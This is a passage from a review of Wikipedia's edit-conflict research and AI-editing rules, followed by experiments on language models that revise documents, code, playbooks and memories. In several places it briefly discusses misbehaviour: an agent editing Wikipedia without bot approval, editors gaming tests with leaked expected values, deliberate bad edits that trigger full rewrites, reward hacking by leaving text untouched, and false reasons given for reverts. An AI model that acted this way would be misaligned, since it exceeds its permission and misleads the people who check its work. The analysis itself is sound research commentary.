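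Halfaker and colleagues observed reverts rather than assigning them at random, so editors who attract reverts may differ from those who don't. Words can also survive because they are bland, so an editor who learns to avoid controversy will look like a better writer by this measure.

An AI agent doesn't get discouraged, so reverting its work may not cause the main harm that Halfaker and colleagues found. But the benefit may also be missing, because an agent that keeps no memory of a revert can repeat the same mistake in its next session. If a developer instead trains agents on how long their words survive, the training will reward text that nobody bothers to remove, whether or not it is useful.

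### When editors tolerate an article and when they change it

Török and colleagues also published a model in 2013 to explain why some edit wars end and others don't. In the model, as Yasseri describes it, each editor's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. When two editors meet, their opinions move closer if the gap between them is within a fixed tolerance. Otherwise neither changes. If the tolerance is low, the editors split into camps that no longer influence each other.

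The article also has a number, which represents the view it expresses. When an editor looks at the article, if the gap between its view and the editor's opinion exceeds the editor's tolerance for articles, the editor changes the article to bring it closer to that opinion. If the gap is within the tolerance, the editor leaves the article alone and shifts their own opinion towards the article's.

Suppose Ana's opinion is 0.2, Ben's is 0.8 and the article is at 0.4. Both tolerate a gap of up to 0.28, and every change covers half the gap. Ana and Ben influence each other only through the article.

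| Who looks at the article | Gap | What moves | Article | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.40 | The article | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 0.20 | Ben | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ana | 0.40 | The article | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ana | 0.20 | Ana | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 0.30 | The article | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ana | 0.25 | Ana | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.70 |

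The edit war ended because Ana and Ben each had a chance to look again at a version they could accept, and moved towards it. Both now find the article acceptable. If they had strictly taken turns from the start, each would have seen only the other's latest edit, and the article would have switched between 0.6 and 0.4 forever. Many AI pipelines make agents take turns in this way.

In the simulations that Yasseri describes, adding the article eventually brought even separate camps to a consensus. That consensus wasn't necessarily the average of the editors' original views. In the example, the article ends at 0.55, although the midpoint between Ana and Ben was 0.5. The consensus also needn't be true, since nothing in the model represents the facts.

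With a fixed group of editors, the conflict in the model always ends, which doesn't match Wikipedia. Török and colleagues therefore let some editors leave at each step and replaced them with new ones who had random opinions. Suppose Cal arrives with an opinion of 0.95. The gap between that opinion and the article is 0.40, so Cal moves the article to 0.75. That is now too far from Ana, at 0.425, who moves it back to about 0.59. Ana's and Ben's opinions had grown closer during their earlier dispute, but Cal wasn't part of it. When an editor leaves, the group also loses any shift in that editor's opinion. If newcomers arrive faster than their opinions can shift toward the article, the conflict never ends.

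The model produces three patterns, depending on turnover, tolerance and the number of editors, and Yasseri matches them to real articles. Some articles, such as the one on the bombing of Dresden, reach a lasting consensus after a fight. Others, such as the one on Japan, alternate between peace and conflict as events bring in more editors. On sensitive topics, where tolerance is low, conflict can be permanent, as it has been for the article on anarchism.

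In the model, freezing an article stabilises it by reducing turnover, which fits Wikipedia's use of page protection. Banning editors with extreme opinions delayed consensus in the simulations, because those editors disturbed the article enough for the group to settle sooner. These results depend on treating a whole article as one number, and they don't cover harassment or lies, which are common reasons for banning people.

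The model gives a reason to worry about AI systems that start a new agent for every task, because they constantly replace all their editors. However, copies of one AI model with the same instructions would probably have similar opinions, which would keep the conflict small. Agents with opposing instructions that they can't revise are a greater danger. An agent ordered to keep a report short will never come to accept a long one, so the step that ends the conflict in the table can't occur.

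### Whether Wikipedia's bots were fighting

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) reported what looked like long conflicts between Wikipedia's bots. Over the ten years to 2010, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other people 3 times. The bots also took much longer to respond, typically about a month. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even simple programs designed to help can undo each other's work for years.

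Geiger and Halfaker answered it the same year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the analysis but also read the bots' edit summaries and what their operators said about the reverts, and found that the great majority of the reverts were routine maintenance.

Redirects, which send readers from one title to another, show how this can happen. Suppose "Lorry" redirects to "Truck". An editor renames "Truck" to "Truck (vehicle)", and a bot updates the redirect. A month later another editor reverses the renaming, and a second bot points the redirect back to "Truck". The redirect page now has the same text as it did before the first renaming, so a program that compares fingerprints records one bot reverting another, even though both edits were correct when made and neither was meant to undo the other.

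Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger argument about what most of these reverts meant, because they examined the reasons for them. The delay of about a month also makes more sense if bots were responding to changes elsewhere than if they were defending their own versions. Their reply doesn't rule out real conflicts, and a few did occur when operators had given bots incompatible rules. Yasseri, who co-wrote the original study, still describes bots as a possible source of persistent conflict.

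The dispute matters for anyone who monitors AI agents by counting reverts. An agent that correctly updates a status file from "passing" to "failing" and back again will leave a log that looks like an edit war. If a designer limits each agent to three reverts a day, the file may stay wrong after the third. Wikipedia exempts reverts of vandalism from its limit because some text needs restoring no matter how often someone changes it. To apply a similar exemption to agents, software would need to determine why an agent made the edit, and an agent trying to win a dispute can give a false reason.

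### What AI may edit

Wikipedia's newest restrictions concern AI. The English edition's first guideline on AI took effect on 24 November 2025 and, as Willison (2025) recorded, covered only new articles that AI had written from scratch. In March 2026 editors replaced it with a stricter one. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

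Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits editors from using AI to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. A later wording, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), narrowed these improvements to "basic copyedits". Editors may also use AI to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. The ban was still in force in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

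Other editions have similar rules. German Wikipedia adopted a ban in February 2026 with support from almost two thirds of voters, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports. The Ukrainian edition followed in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Both also make an exception for translation.

The copyediting exception is like the rule that LiRA's editor may polish a draft but not change its facts, and it is just as hard to enforce. According to the guideline, models can go beyond their instructions and change a passage in ways its sources don't support. A person therefore has to compare the meaning of the old and new text.

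An agent that edits by itself also needs approval as a bot. Gizmodo reported that Wikipedia editors blocked an AI agent named TomWikiAssist for running without this approval. A March 2026 post on the agent's blog conceded that the block followed the rules, but complained that its edits had been accurate and had cited sources. Even if they were, the approval rule lets people examine a program before it makes thousands of edits, while they can still check all of them. In June, Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, gave a broader reason for restricting AI edits, which is that models invent facts. Newer models do this less, but Wales still called the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

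Editors who ignore the ban may be hard to catch. Some people naturally write like a language model, so the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence before anyone imposes sanctions. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, reports that a high AI-detector score also isn't enough to justify deleting an article without discussion. Volunteers instead look through an editor's past edits and check whether the sources support the text. In an article on a beetle species, an AI-written passage cited real but off-topic German and French sources. The French source was about a different organism.

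This checking takes far longer than generating the text. To reduce the imbalance, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers revert a whole series of edits without reviewing each one. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that were very probably AI-generated. In addition, either the person who made them must be blocked for using AI, be inactive or have agreed to the clean-up, or editors must have agreed to it at a noticeboard.

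Anyone may restore the removed text, but must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it. Restoring therefore takes longer than reverting, whereas the three-revert rule gives each side the same number of reverts. Under the guideline, some accurate text will stay removed because nobody has time to check it. A designer could apply the same principle to AI agents by letting a reviewer undo everything an agent wrote after a discovered failure, and requiring another agent or a person to verify each part before restoring it. If agents do the verifying, however, restoring text could become as quick as generating it, and the safeguard would depend on whether they had read the sources.

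## Experiments on AI models that revise documents

In experiments, models revising a document often change more than they were asked to, and the damage can build up over many edits. Wikipedia's copyediting exception depends on a model being able to improve a passage and leave everything else alone. Researchers have tried to prevent unrequested changes by restricting the form of an edit, by instructing models to preserve the original, and by training them to do so. Most of these experiments involve one model working alone, so they provide more evidence about what an agent does to a text than about how agents treat each other's work.

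### Models that output edits

Around 2019 and 2020, researchers built several models that could only output edits. Two of them, LaserTagger and GECToR, are taggers, which label each word with an operation such as keep, delete or add instead of writing a new sentence. Researchers used taggers for tasks like correcting grammar and simplifying text, as Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) recount in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*.

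A tagger can correct "She go to school every days" by labeling four words "keep" and replacing "go" with "goes" and "days" with "day". The words labeled "keep" can't change by accident. Large language models later made it easy to request any kind of revision in plain language, but they often return a full rewrite, in which any word can change by accident.

People who work on grammar correction have long disagreed about how much a correction should change. A minimal edit of the example gives "She goes to school every day", and a fluent edit might give "She attends school daily". Minimal edits show learners exactly what they got wrong and are less likely to alter the meaning. Supporters of fluent edits point out that a sentence can be grammatical and still sound unnatural. When several agents share a text, a fluent edit may also replace wording that another agent chose deliberately.

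Language models tend to edit for fluency even when the task calls for minimal corrections. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs no extra training. The same model corrects a sentence several times, and software keeps only the edits that most of the versions share. Suppose three attempts at correcting "She go to school every days" give "She goes to school every day", "She goes to school each day" and "She goes to class every day". All three change "go" and "days", but only one changes "every" and only one changes "school", so the result is the minimal correction, "She goes to school every day".

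Voting across several attempts filters out arbitrary edits that a model makes only occasionally, but not a mistake that it makes most of the time. It also discards a correct edit that appears in only one attempt.

### What twenty edits do to a document

Laban and colleagues wanted to measure how well models preserve documents over many edits, without paying experts to write a correct answer for each edit. Their test, DELEGATE-52, uses pairs of edits that reverse each other. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by expense type. In a new session, the model merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference in content is damage. Ten such round trips make 20 edits.

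For each of the 52 fields, the researchers wrote a program that extracts a document's contents and compares them with the original. They also tried GPT 5.4 as the judge, but its ratings matched the programs' scores only moderately, so a model that reviews another agent's edits may also miss small changes that matter.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus 73% and GPT 5.4 72%. On average, the 19 models tested preserved about half. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

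The losses were sudden, unlike in the earlier example where each pass replaced a random tenth of the text. Models preserved nearly everything in most round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These failures caused about 80% of the damage. Checking the document after every edit could therefore catch most of it, but counting changed words would be a poor check because a model that splits the accounts correctly also changes almost the whole document.

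Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest models mainly introduced errors into the content they kept. A ban on deletion would therefore help the strongest models least.

Corruption was worse in longer documents. GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. Tasks that reorganised a whole document were also harder than those that changed it in a few places. Both results suggest local edits would help, since a model that outputs one paragraph has less text to corrupt.

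Laban and colleagues tested four models that had tools to read files, write files and run code. A model could use code to replace a single phrase and leave the rest of the file untouched.

| Model | Content preserved without tools | Content preserved with tools | Edits made by writing files | Edits made by running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 49% | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 47% | 39% |
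| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 81% | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 75% | 10% |

All four models did worse with tools. But the experiment didn't test an edit restriction, because the models could still write out whole files. GPT 5.1 and GPT 4.1 usually did so, and their performance dropped the most with tools. They are also weaker models in general, so their way of editing may not explain the larger drop. Tools also made the models process two to five times as much input, which can itself reduce accuracy.

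After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft, where the researchers work, published a clarification titled *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It puts the loss at 19–34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. It describes the test as a deliberate stress test with simplified tools, and notes that commercial systems can add checks and human oversight. The measure of corruption also leaves out whether the model completed the task and whether a user would be satisfied. These points fairly limit what the result shows about commercial products, but they matter less for a pipeline in which agents edit a file many times and nobody checks it in between.

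The newest models in the test date from March 2026, and scores had risen quickly before that. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o preserved only 15%. Current models may therefore do much better than those tested.

### Changing too much and too little

Newer systems still make changes that nobody requested. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three products on 170 tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and documents. One product was OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol. On the 50 easiest tasks, Codex made every requested change but failed eight of the tasks because a hidden worksheet had become visible.

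No product passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, each of which involved three linked files. On average, Codex scored 80 out of 100 for preserving what should stay the same but only 44 for making the required changes. Returning the files untouched would have scored 100 for preservation and 0 for the changes.

The zero pass rate may overstate the problem, because a single failed check fails the whole task, some checks require exact wording, and Wu and Wu did not compare the verdicts with human judgment. Still, several of the errors they describe would matter to a user. The product WorkBuddy changed a rule so that flights 15 minutes late counted as delayed, but a summary still listed one such flight as on time. In another task, WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice must comply with the rules.

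An edit limit could make the first kind of error more common, just as it can leave a function half renamed. It also wouldn't reliably prevent the second kind, because even a small edit can drop a condition.

### Software that enforces local edits

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that restricts how a model edits research papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The model names a span of at most 40 lines and supplies a replacement. Software accepts the edit only if it recognises every citation, the paper still compiles without a serious error, and every reported result appears in the experiment's log. Otherwise, the software restores the last good version.

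In the main test, Yang put eight kinds of fault, such as an invented citation or an unmatched brace, into each of 24 short articles. PatchWrite's local edits preserved an unrelated sentence about a neural network's 12 layers in all 192 cases, while rewriting the whole section preserved it in none. However, Yang had scripted both kinds of repair, and the scripted rewrite always changed 12 layers to 16. The test therefore shows that the software works as designed, but not how often a real model would make such a mistake.

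Yang also had a live model, qwen3.7-plus, propose edits for the same 192 faults. The software accepted 144 of the edits, and 135 repaired the fault. Eight of the accepted edits failed to preserve the sentence about the layers, even though each edit covered at most 40 lines. In such short articles, 40 lines can easily include text unrelated to the fault.

In all 48 rejected proposals, the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which PatchWrite doesn't allow. Yang then told the model to turn unwanted lines into comments, which stay in the source file but don't appear in the finished paper. PatchWrite accepted every edit after that, and the number of repaired faults rose to 163. For one kind of fault, however, the model commented out the marker of the problem instead of removing it, which Yang's strict check didn't count as a repair. Agents under an append-only rule would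 leave similar unwanted text in the file.

Strict formats can also block good edits from strong models. Willison (2026), in *Better Models*, relays a report that newer Claude models, unlike older ones, sometimes add invented fields when they use the edit tool in Pi, a coding agent. The edit itself is usually correct, but Pi rejects it and prompts the model to retry.

PatchWrite has two weaknesses that an agent could exploit. First, if the model's edit is invalid or fails a check, the system falls back on rewriting the whole section, so an agent could submit a bad edit on purpose to trigger a full rewrite. It would be safer for the system to leave the text alone and alert a person. Second, the check on numbers only tests whether each number appears in the log, so an edit could swap a new method's accuracy with that of the older method it beat and still pass.

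*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) divides code editing among three agents. A planner lists the changes without writing code, an editor carries them out and a verifier runs the tests. The instructions tell the editor to apply the plan literally and preserve unrelated code, but the system relies on the editor to comply. If a test fails, the editor receives a description of the failure and can try again up to three times.

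SAFEdit completed 68.6% of 445 tasks, compared with 60.0% for a single agent. Retries added 17.4 percentage points, so only about 51% of its first attempts succeeded. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the retries, with little evidence that small edits contributed. The same tests are used to guide the retries and to measure success, and the feedback can include a test's expected value. An editor could use that value to pass the test without fixing the code.

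*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses the contradictions that local edits can create in a document. The system first maps how the document's parts depend on each other. For example, a proof in section 7 may rely on a theorem in section 3, even if the two passages share few words. When the model edits the theorem, LEDGER shows it the proof and other related passages instead of the whole document. After the edit, LEDGER checks for broken references and inconsistent terms.

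Averaged over six models, LEDGER raised a measure of consistency from about 56% to 76%, and the share of edits that met every criterion from 41% to 78%. The method it was mainly compared with also changed only the target section, but gave the model the whole document. The improvement therefore came from what the model read and how the system checked its work, not from limiting what it could edit. Laban and colleagues' results also suggest that what a model reads matters, since GPT 5.4 preserved 78% of the content without irrelevant files and 72% with them.

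A pipeline that lets each agent edit only its own section needs something like LEDGER's map. An agent that changes a theorem can't correct the proof if the proof is in another agent's section, so the software has to notify the other agent of the change.

### Why correct repairs can be too large

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) studies over-editing, which is fixing a bug correctly but changing more code than the fix requires. The paper follows a blog post from the same year, *Coding Models Are Doing Too Much*. In one example, changing a single line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to handle unusual inputs that no test covered. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the same tests.

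To measure over-editing, the researchers took 400 short working programs and put one or two small bugs into each, so they knew the smallest intended repair. They then measured the fraction of the program's tokens that the model changed and subtracted the fraction that the intended repair would change. For example, if a program has 100 tokens and the repair replaces one, a model that replaces 21 tokens has an excess of 0.20.

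GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fixed 82% of the programs, but its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer didn't consistently make smaller edits.

The measure is imperfect because a bug can have more than one good fix. A reviewer who examined 100 large repairs found that about 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were valid alternatives. Nearly two thirds of the largest repairs from five leading models added general checks or fallbacks, and about a third changed the program's return values or side effects. Such a change can break another agent's code even if every test passes.

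When the researchers told models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of bugs fixed rose by 2.3 percentage points. However, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* found that models such as GPT-5.1-Codex passed more than 76% of its tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when the prompt asked for minimal fixes. Letting the models work as agents or try repeatedly didn't help much.

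ETH SRI, a research lab in Zurich, found that coding agents tend to submit a change even if someone has already fixed the bug. Telling the agents that leaving the code alone counted as a success effectively reduced these unnecessary changes. A pipeline that rewards every agent for contributing would encourage them.

### Rewarding models for smaller edits

Laban and colleagues warn that a model trained on their round trips and rewarded for preserving text might learn to get a perfect score by leaving the document unedited or by keeping a spare copy of the original in it.

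Zhu and colleagues avoided this by requiring the repair to work. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, with a reward of −0.2 for a failed repair and

0.1 − excess

for a successful one. In the 100-token example, replacing 21 tokens earns −0.10. Replacing 41 earns −0.30, which is worse than failing to fix the bug at all. A model trained this way could in principle learn to give up whenever it can't find a small repair.

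There is little sign that it did. On kinds of bugs absent from its training, the model fixed 78%, with an average excess of 0.050. A version rewarded only for working repairs fixed 74%, with an average excess of 0.189. On real bugs in Java programs, training reduced the average edit from 52 tokens to 35, while the share of bugs fixed fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. The small model fixed so few of these bugs that the comparison is weak evidence about harder work.

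Training on examples of minimal repairs went much worse. The model fixed 93% of the kinds of bugs it had seen but only 46% of new kinds, and it became worse at programming in general.

The reward works partly because the researchers knew how large each repair needed to be. They subtracted that amount, so a model isn't penalized for a large edit when the bug requires one. In ordinary work nobody knows the right size in advance, and a flat penalty on edits would also discourage necessary changes.

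Ziegenbein and colleagues used a reward that doesn't count words at all. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make rude or unclear arguments more appropriate for a discussion, through separate edits that a writer can accept or reject one at a time. An edit passes if it meets three conditions:

- The sentence keeps a similar meaning, using a threshold that 99% of human edits in a large collection meet.
- The sentence remains at least as fluent when the software applies this edit alone, so accepting one edit doesn't depend on accepting another.
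- The pattern of kept, deleted and added words resembles the patterns in human edits.

Separate models judge each condition. The first part of the reward, r_edit, is the share of edits that pass. For the second part, r_arg, the software applies only the passing edits and another model scores how appropriate the argument has become. If no edit passes, r_arg is zero. The total is

α × r_arg + (1 − α) × r_edit,

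where α sets the balance between them. If three of four edits pass, the new argument scores 0.6 and α is 0.5, the reward is 0.675. A single safe edit would earn full marks on r_edit, so r_arg has to give the model a reason to do more.

The researchers removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed, and tested each version on 225 inappropriate arguments.

| Version of the model | Edits that pass | Arguments made appropriate by all edits | Arguments made appropriate by passing edits only |
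|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Rewarded for appropriateness only | 32% | 90% | 32% |
| Full reward | 67% | 42% | 36% |
| Without the meaning condition | 51% | 67% | 37% |
| Without the fluency condition | 33% | 76% | 35% |
| Without the pattern condition | 71% | 43% | 35% |

The fluency condition mattered most for producing passing edits. The case for the pattern condition is weaker. It raised the number of passing edits from 996 to 1,221, but a larger share of edits passed all three conditions without it.

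If a user accepts every edit, the model trained with the full reward changes too little in one round. It fixes 42% of the arguments, while the other version fixes 90% by moving much further from the original text. The full-reward model still proposed about 1,800 edits, roughly as many as before training. If the user accepts only edits that pass, the full reward does slightly better, at 36% against 32%.

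Human judges noticed less difference between the edits themselves. They rated how human-like the edits were at 4.46 out of 5 with the full reward and 4.42 before training. Only the improvement in fluency was statistically significant.

Running the trained model on its own output for 11 rounds raised the share of appropriate arguments from 42% to about 66%. Each edit stayed close in meaning to the sentence it changed, but the arguments as a whole drifted far from the originals, which a limit on each edit would not prevent. The edits also became less fluent. Even so, when judges compared four versions of 100 arguments for overall quality, they ranked the 11-round version first in 82% of cases. A cumulative limit could have reduced the drift, but it might also have blocked revisions that the judges preferred.

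## Experiments on instructions and notes that AI agents keep updating

Agents also edit written guidance for later agents. After a task, an agent can write down what it learned so that the next agent can avoid its mistakes without anyone retraining the model. Researchers call this text a playbook, a memory, a skill or a system instruction, depending on its format and how agents read it. An error in this text can do more harm than one in an ordinary report, because every agent that reads the text may act on the error.

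Researchers mostly evaluate these instructions and notes by how well agents perform while using them, not by how much of the original wording is kept. A rewrite can therefore score well even if it changes every sentence, or badly if it deletes a single crucial rule.

### A playbook that collapsed in one step

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that ruined its own notes in a single edit. The model was using Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model rewrites all of its notes after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

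The researchers call this context collapse. It resembles the sudden losses that Laban and colleagues found when models repeatedly edited documents. One example shows that a full rewrite can destroy a playbook, but not how often this happens.

Their own system, ACE, divides the work among three roles. A generator attempts tasks and marks which notes helped or misled it. A reflector studies these attempts and extracts lessons, which a curator turns into short new entries. The playbook is a numbered list, and each item has counters for how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary software, not a model, merges the new entries into the list, so existing items stay unchanged.

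ACE's software adds items to the playbook and also removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook becomes too long for the model to read.

The researchers also ran ACE without incremental updates, the small additions it makes to the playbook. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the average of two completion measures was 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% with ACE but no incremental updates, and 70.3% with the complete system. Incremental updates therefore account for 13.4 of the 17 points that ACE gained. Removing both the reflector and the repeated passes over the training tasks had a smaller effect, lowering the average on a wider set of tasks from 59.4% to 55.1%, compared with 42.4% without a playbook.

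Safely added notes can still be wrong. On a test of labelling financial documents, the model scored 70.7% without a playbook. When ACE updated the playbook during the test, the score rose to 76.7% if ACE could see the correct answers after each attempt, but fell to 67.3% if it couldn't.

The researchers also added a reflector instructed to write harmful lessons. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1% when it acted at every fifth step, and to 66.7% when it acted at every step. On average, ACE tolerates occasional bad notes fairly well. But a harmful note about a rare task can have little effect on the average, and that kind of note may matter most.

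### When small edits pile up

In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, Hsu and Lu (2026) found that careful small edits can stop helping as a text grows. They studied a telecom customer-service agent that reads the same long instruction at every turn. In each of ten rounds, the agent handled 42 customer problems, a model diagnosed its failures, and the system revised the instruction. The mix of problems changed between rounds, so a revision that helped with one kind could undo earlier progress on another.

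One version of the system kept the instruction as flat text. A model revised it in a single call, using the diagnosis to make targeted additions and refinements. The model was prompted to leave unrelated content intact, avoid compressing the text and resolve any conflicts or duplicates. It still output the whole instruction each time, so the restriction held only if the model followed the prompt.

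The other version, GRACE, splits the instruction into separate rules and facts, 335 of them at the start, and records how they relate. For example, one rule may be an exception to another or a step that must come first. Each update has several stages:

1. A model proposes adding, changing or removing individual items, but cannot merge them.
2. It updates the links between the changed items and the rest.
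3. It looks for contradictions and redundancy among the changed items and those linked to them. It can then repair the problems it finds, and only at this stage may it merge items.
4. It converts the result into patches, and software copies all the other text unchanged.

For example, a new rule might require the agent to restart a customer's phone first, while an old one requires it to check the SIM card first. If the two rules are linked, the third stage should find the conflict without rereading the whole instruction.

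Hsu and Lu measured reliability as the share of 66 new problems that the agent solved in all three attempts. With the original instruction, which had 23,363 characters, the agent's reliability was 0.091. The results below are averages over five runs.

| Version | Reliability after 6 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.530 | 0.594 | 0.661 | 51,413 |
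| GRACE without the check-and-merge stage | 0.458 | 0.303 | 0.248 | 54,893 |
| Incrementally edited flat text | 0.215 | 0.236 | 0.191 | 82,592 |

The flat text ended up 1.6 times as long as GRACE's and never collapsed the way the notes in Dynamic Cheatsheet did. A full rewrite therefore doesn't always shrink a text, and when the prompt forbids compression, the text can grow too long instead.

Length doesn't explain all of the difference in reliability. Without the check-and-merge stage, GRACE's instruction was only 7% longer, but the agent was far less reliable. Hsu and Lu attribute the decline to a lack of consolidation. An audit by language models found slightly more redundancy in that version than in the full one and about as many contradictions, but it covered only one run of each. The stage both merges items and repairs contradictions, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

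The results come from one domain and one agent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is weak by late-2026 standards. GRACE also had a larger computing budget, with about six model calls per update, compared with about three for the version without the check-and-merge stage and one for the flat-text version. Some of GRACE's advantage might disappear if the flat-text model also had six calls to check its work. Still, the worst of the five GRACE runs finished at 0.424, well above the best flat-text run at 0.258.

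Hsu and Lu did not test ACE itself, so the experiment doesn't show that ACE would fail in the same way. The flat text they tested had no numbered items or usage counters, and a model rewrote it instead of software merging in new entries.

### Memories that keep every mistake

A memory can consist of records of past tasks instead of rules. When a new task arrives, software retrieves the most similar records and shows them to the agent as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared policies for adding records, using three agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o mini. One agent answered questions about medical records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one classified attacks on a computer network.

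| Policy for adding records | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never add to the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add tasks that a model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only tasks with correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding everything, the purest form of an append-only rule, was worse than learning nothing for the first two agents and made almost no difference for the third. The researchers attribute this to agents imitating the records they retrieve. If a new task closely resembles an old one, the agent tends to produce a similar output, including any mistake. Software then stores the new mistake as another example, which spreads the error.

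The strictest policy's results are a best case, because the researchers simulated a human reviewer by checking each result against the known answer. A model reviewer was less reliable. In the driving test, it accepted so many bad records that the agent did worse than with the initial examples alone.

Xiong and colleagues also tested deletion. Their combined policy removes records that agents rarely retrieve and records that led to poor results when agents used them as examples. Selective addition and deletion together beat unrestricted growth by an average of 10 percentage points. This figure doesn't isolate the benefit of deletion, since the strictest addition policy alone beat adding everything by 3 to 26 points.

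In a shared memory, one agent's errors can also reach agents that never worked on the original task. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes research in which an evaluator's bias was preserved in stored records and spread to later agents. No level of contamination was safe, even with ideal consolidation. Designers therefore have to control what enters the memory as well as clean it up later.

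### When consolidation damages good notes

Consolidating experiences into general lessons can do harm even if every experience was correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update a set of general lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds of updates, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When the model drew its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

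The researchers then ran a larger test of 33 puzzles ten times. Average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory and 38.5% with a memory that had been through ten rounds of updates. This is a better estimate of the damage than the fall from 100% to 53%, because the model may not be able to solve a puzzle every time just because it solved it once.

The lessons a model draws from experience can go wrong in several ways. The model may combine experiences that only look alike, or learn a pattern that fits only a narrow set of examples. It may also drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, such as by shortening "Restart the router if the light is red" to "Restart the router". That edit only deletes words, and the result sounds more general and useful than the original.

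In another experiment, agents could keep a full record of each puzzle, delete it or consolidate it into a lesson. They mostly kept the records, and they were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate every time. Agents that could keep and delete records but not consolidate them did equally well. In this setting, deletion was useful even when agents couldn't merge or rewrite records.

Giving a stronger agent full control of its memory didn't prevent a decline. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% without a memory; with one, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory.

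The same paper reports more mixed results for ACE. On AppWorld, the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without a memory and 73% when it could read full records of earlier attempts. With ACE, it completed 76% if the reflector had correct answers to learn from, but only 65% if it didn't. ACE's small additions may therefore protect existing notes, but the notes may not be more useful than the records they are based on.

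Keeping only raw records works only temporarily, because append-only text eventually outgrows what an agent can read. Separate records can also be hard to combine. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), which tested only three histories, an agent that rewrote its text memory answered 71% of questions that drew on several sessions, while an agent that never rewrote it answered none. These results may differ from those on puzzles because one similar record can be enough to solve a puzzle, whereas these questions require combining information from separate occasions.

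Merging notes cautiously may therefore be better than either extreme. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) found that merging notes only when their topics were closely related worked better than delaying updates. Forcing everything into a single-topic summary also lowered scores slightly.

### Systems that name each edit

Two systems from late 2026 make a model specify the operator and the target of every edit. *SYNAPSE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to skills, documents that explain how to do a kind of task. One skill included an instruction to leave out units when answering questions about scanned documents, so an agent asked for a company's turnover answered "41,809.82" instead of "41,809.82 crores" (a crore is ten million).

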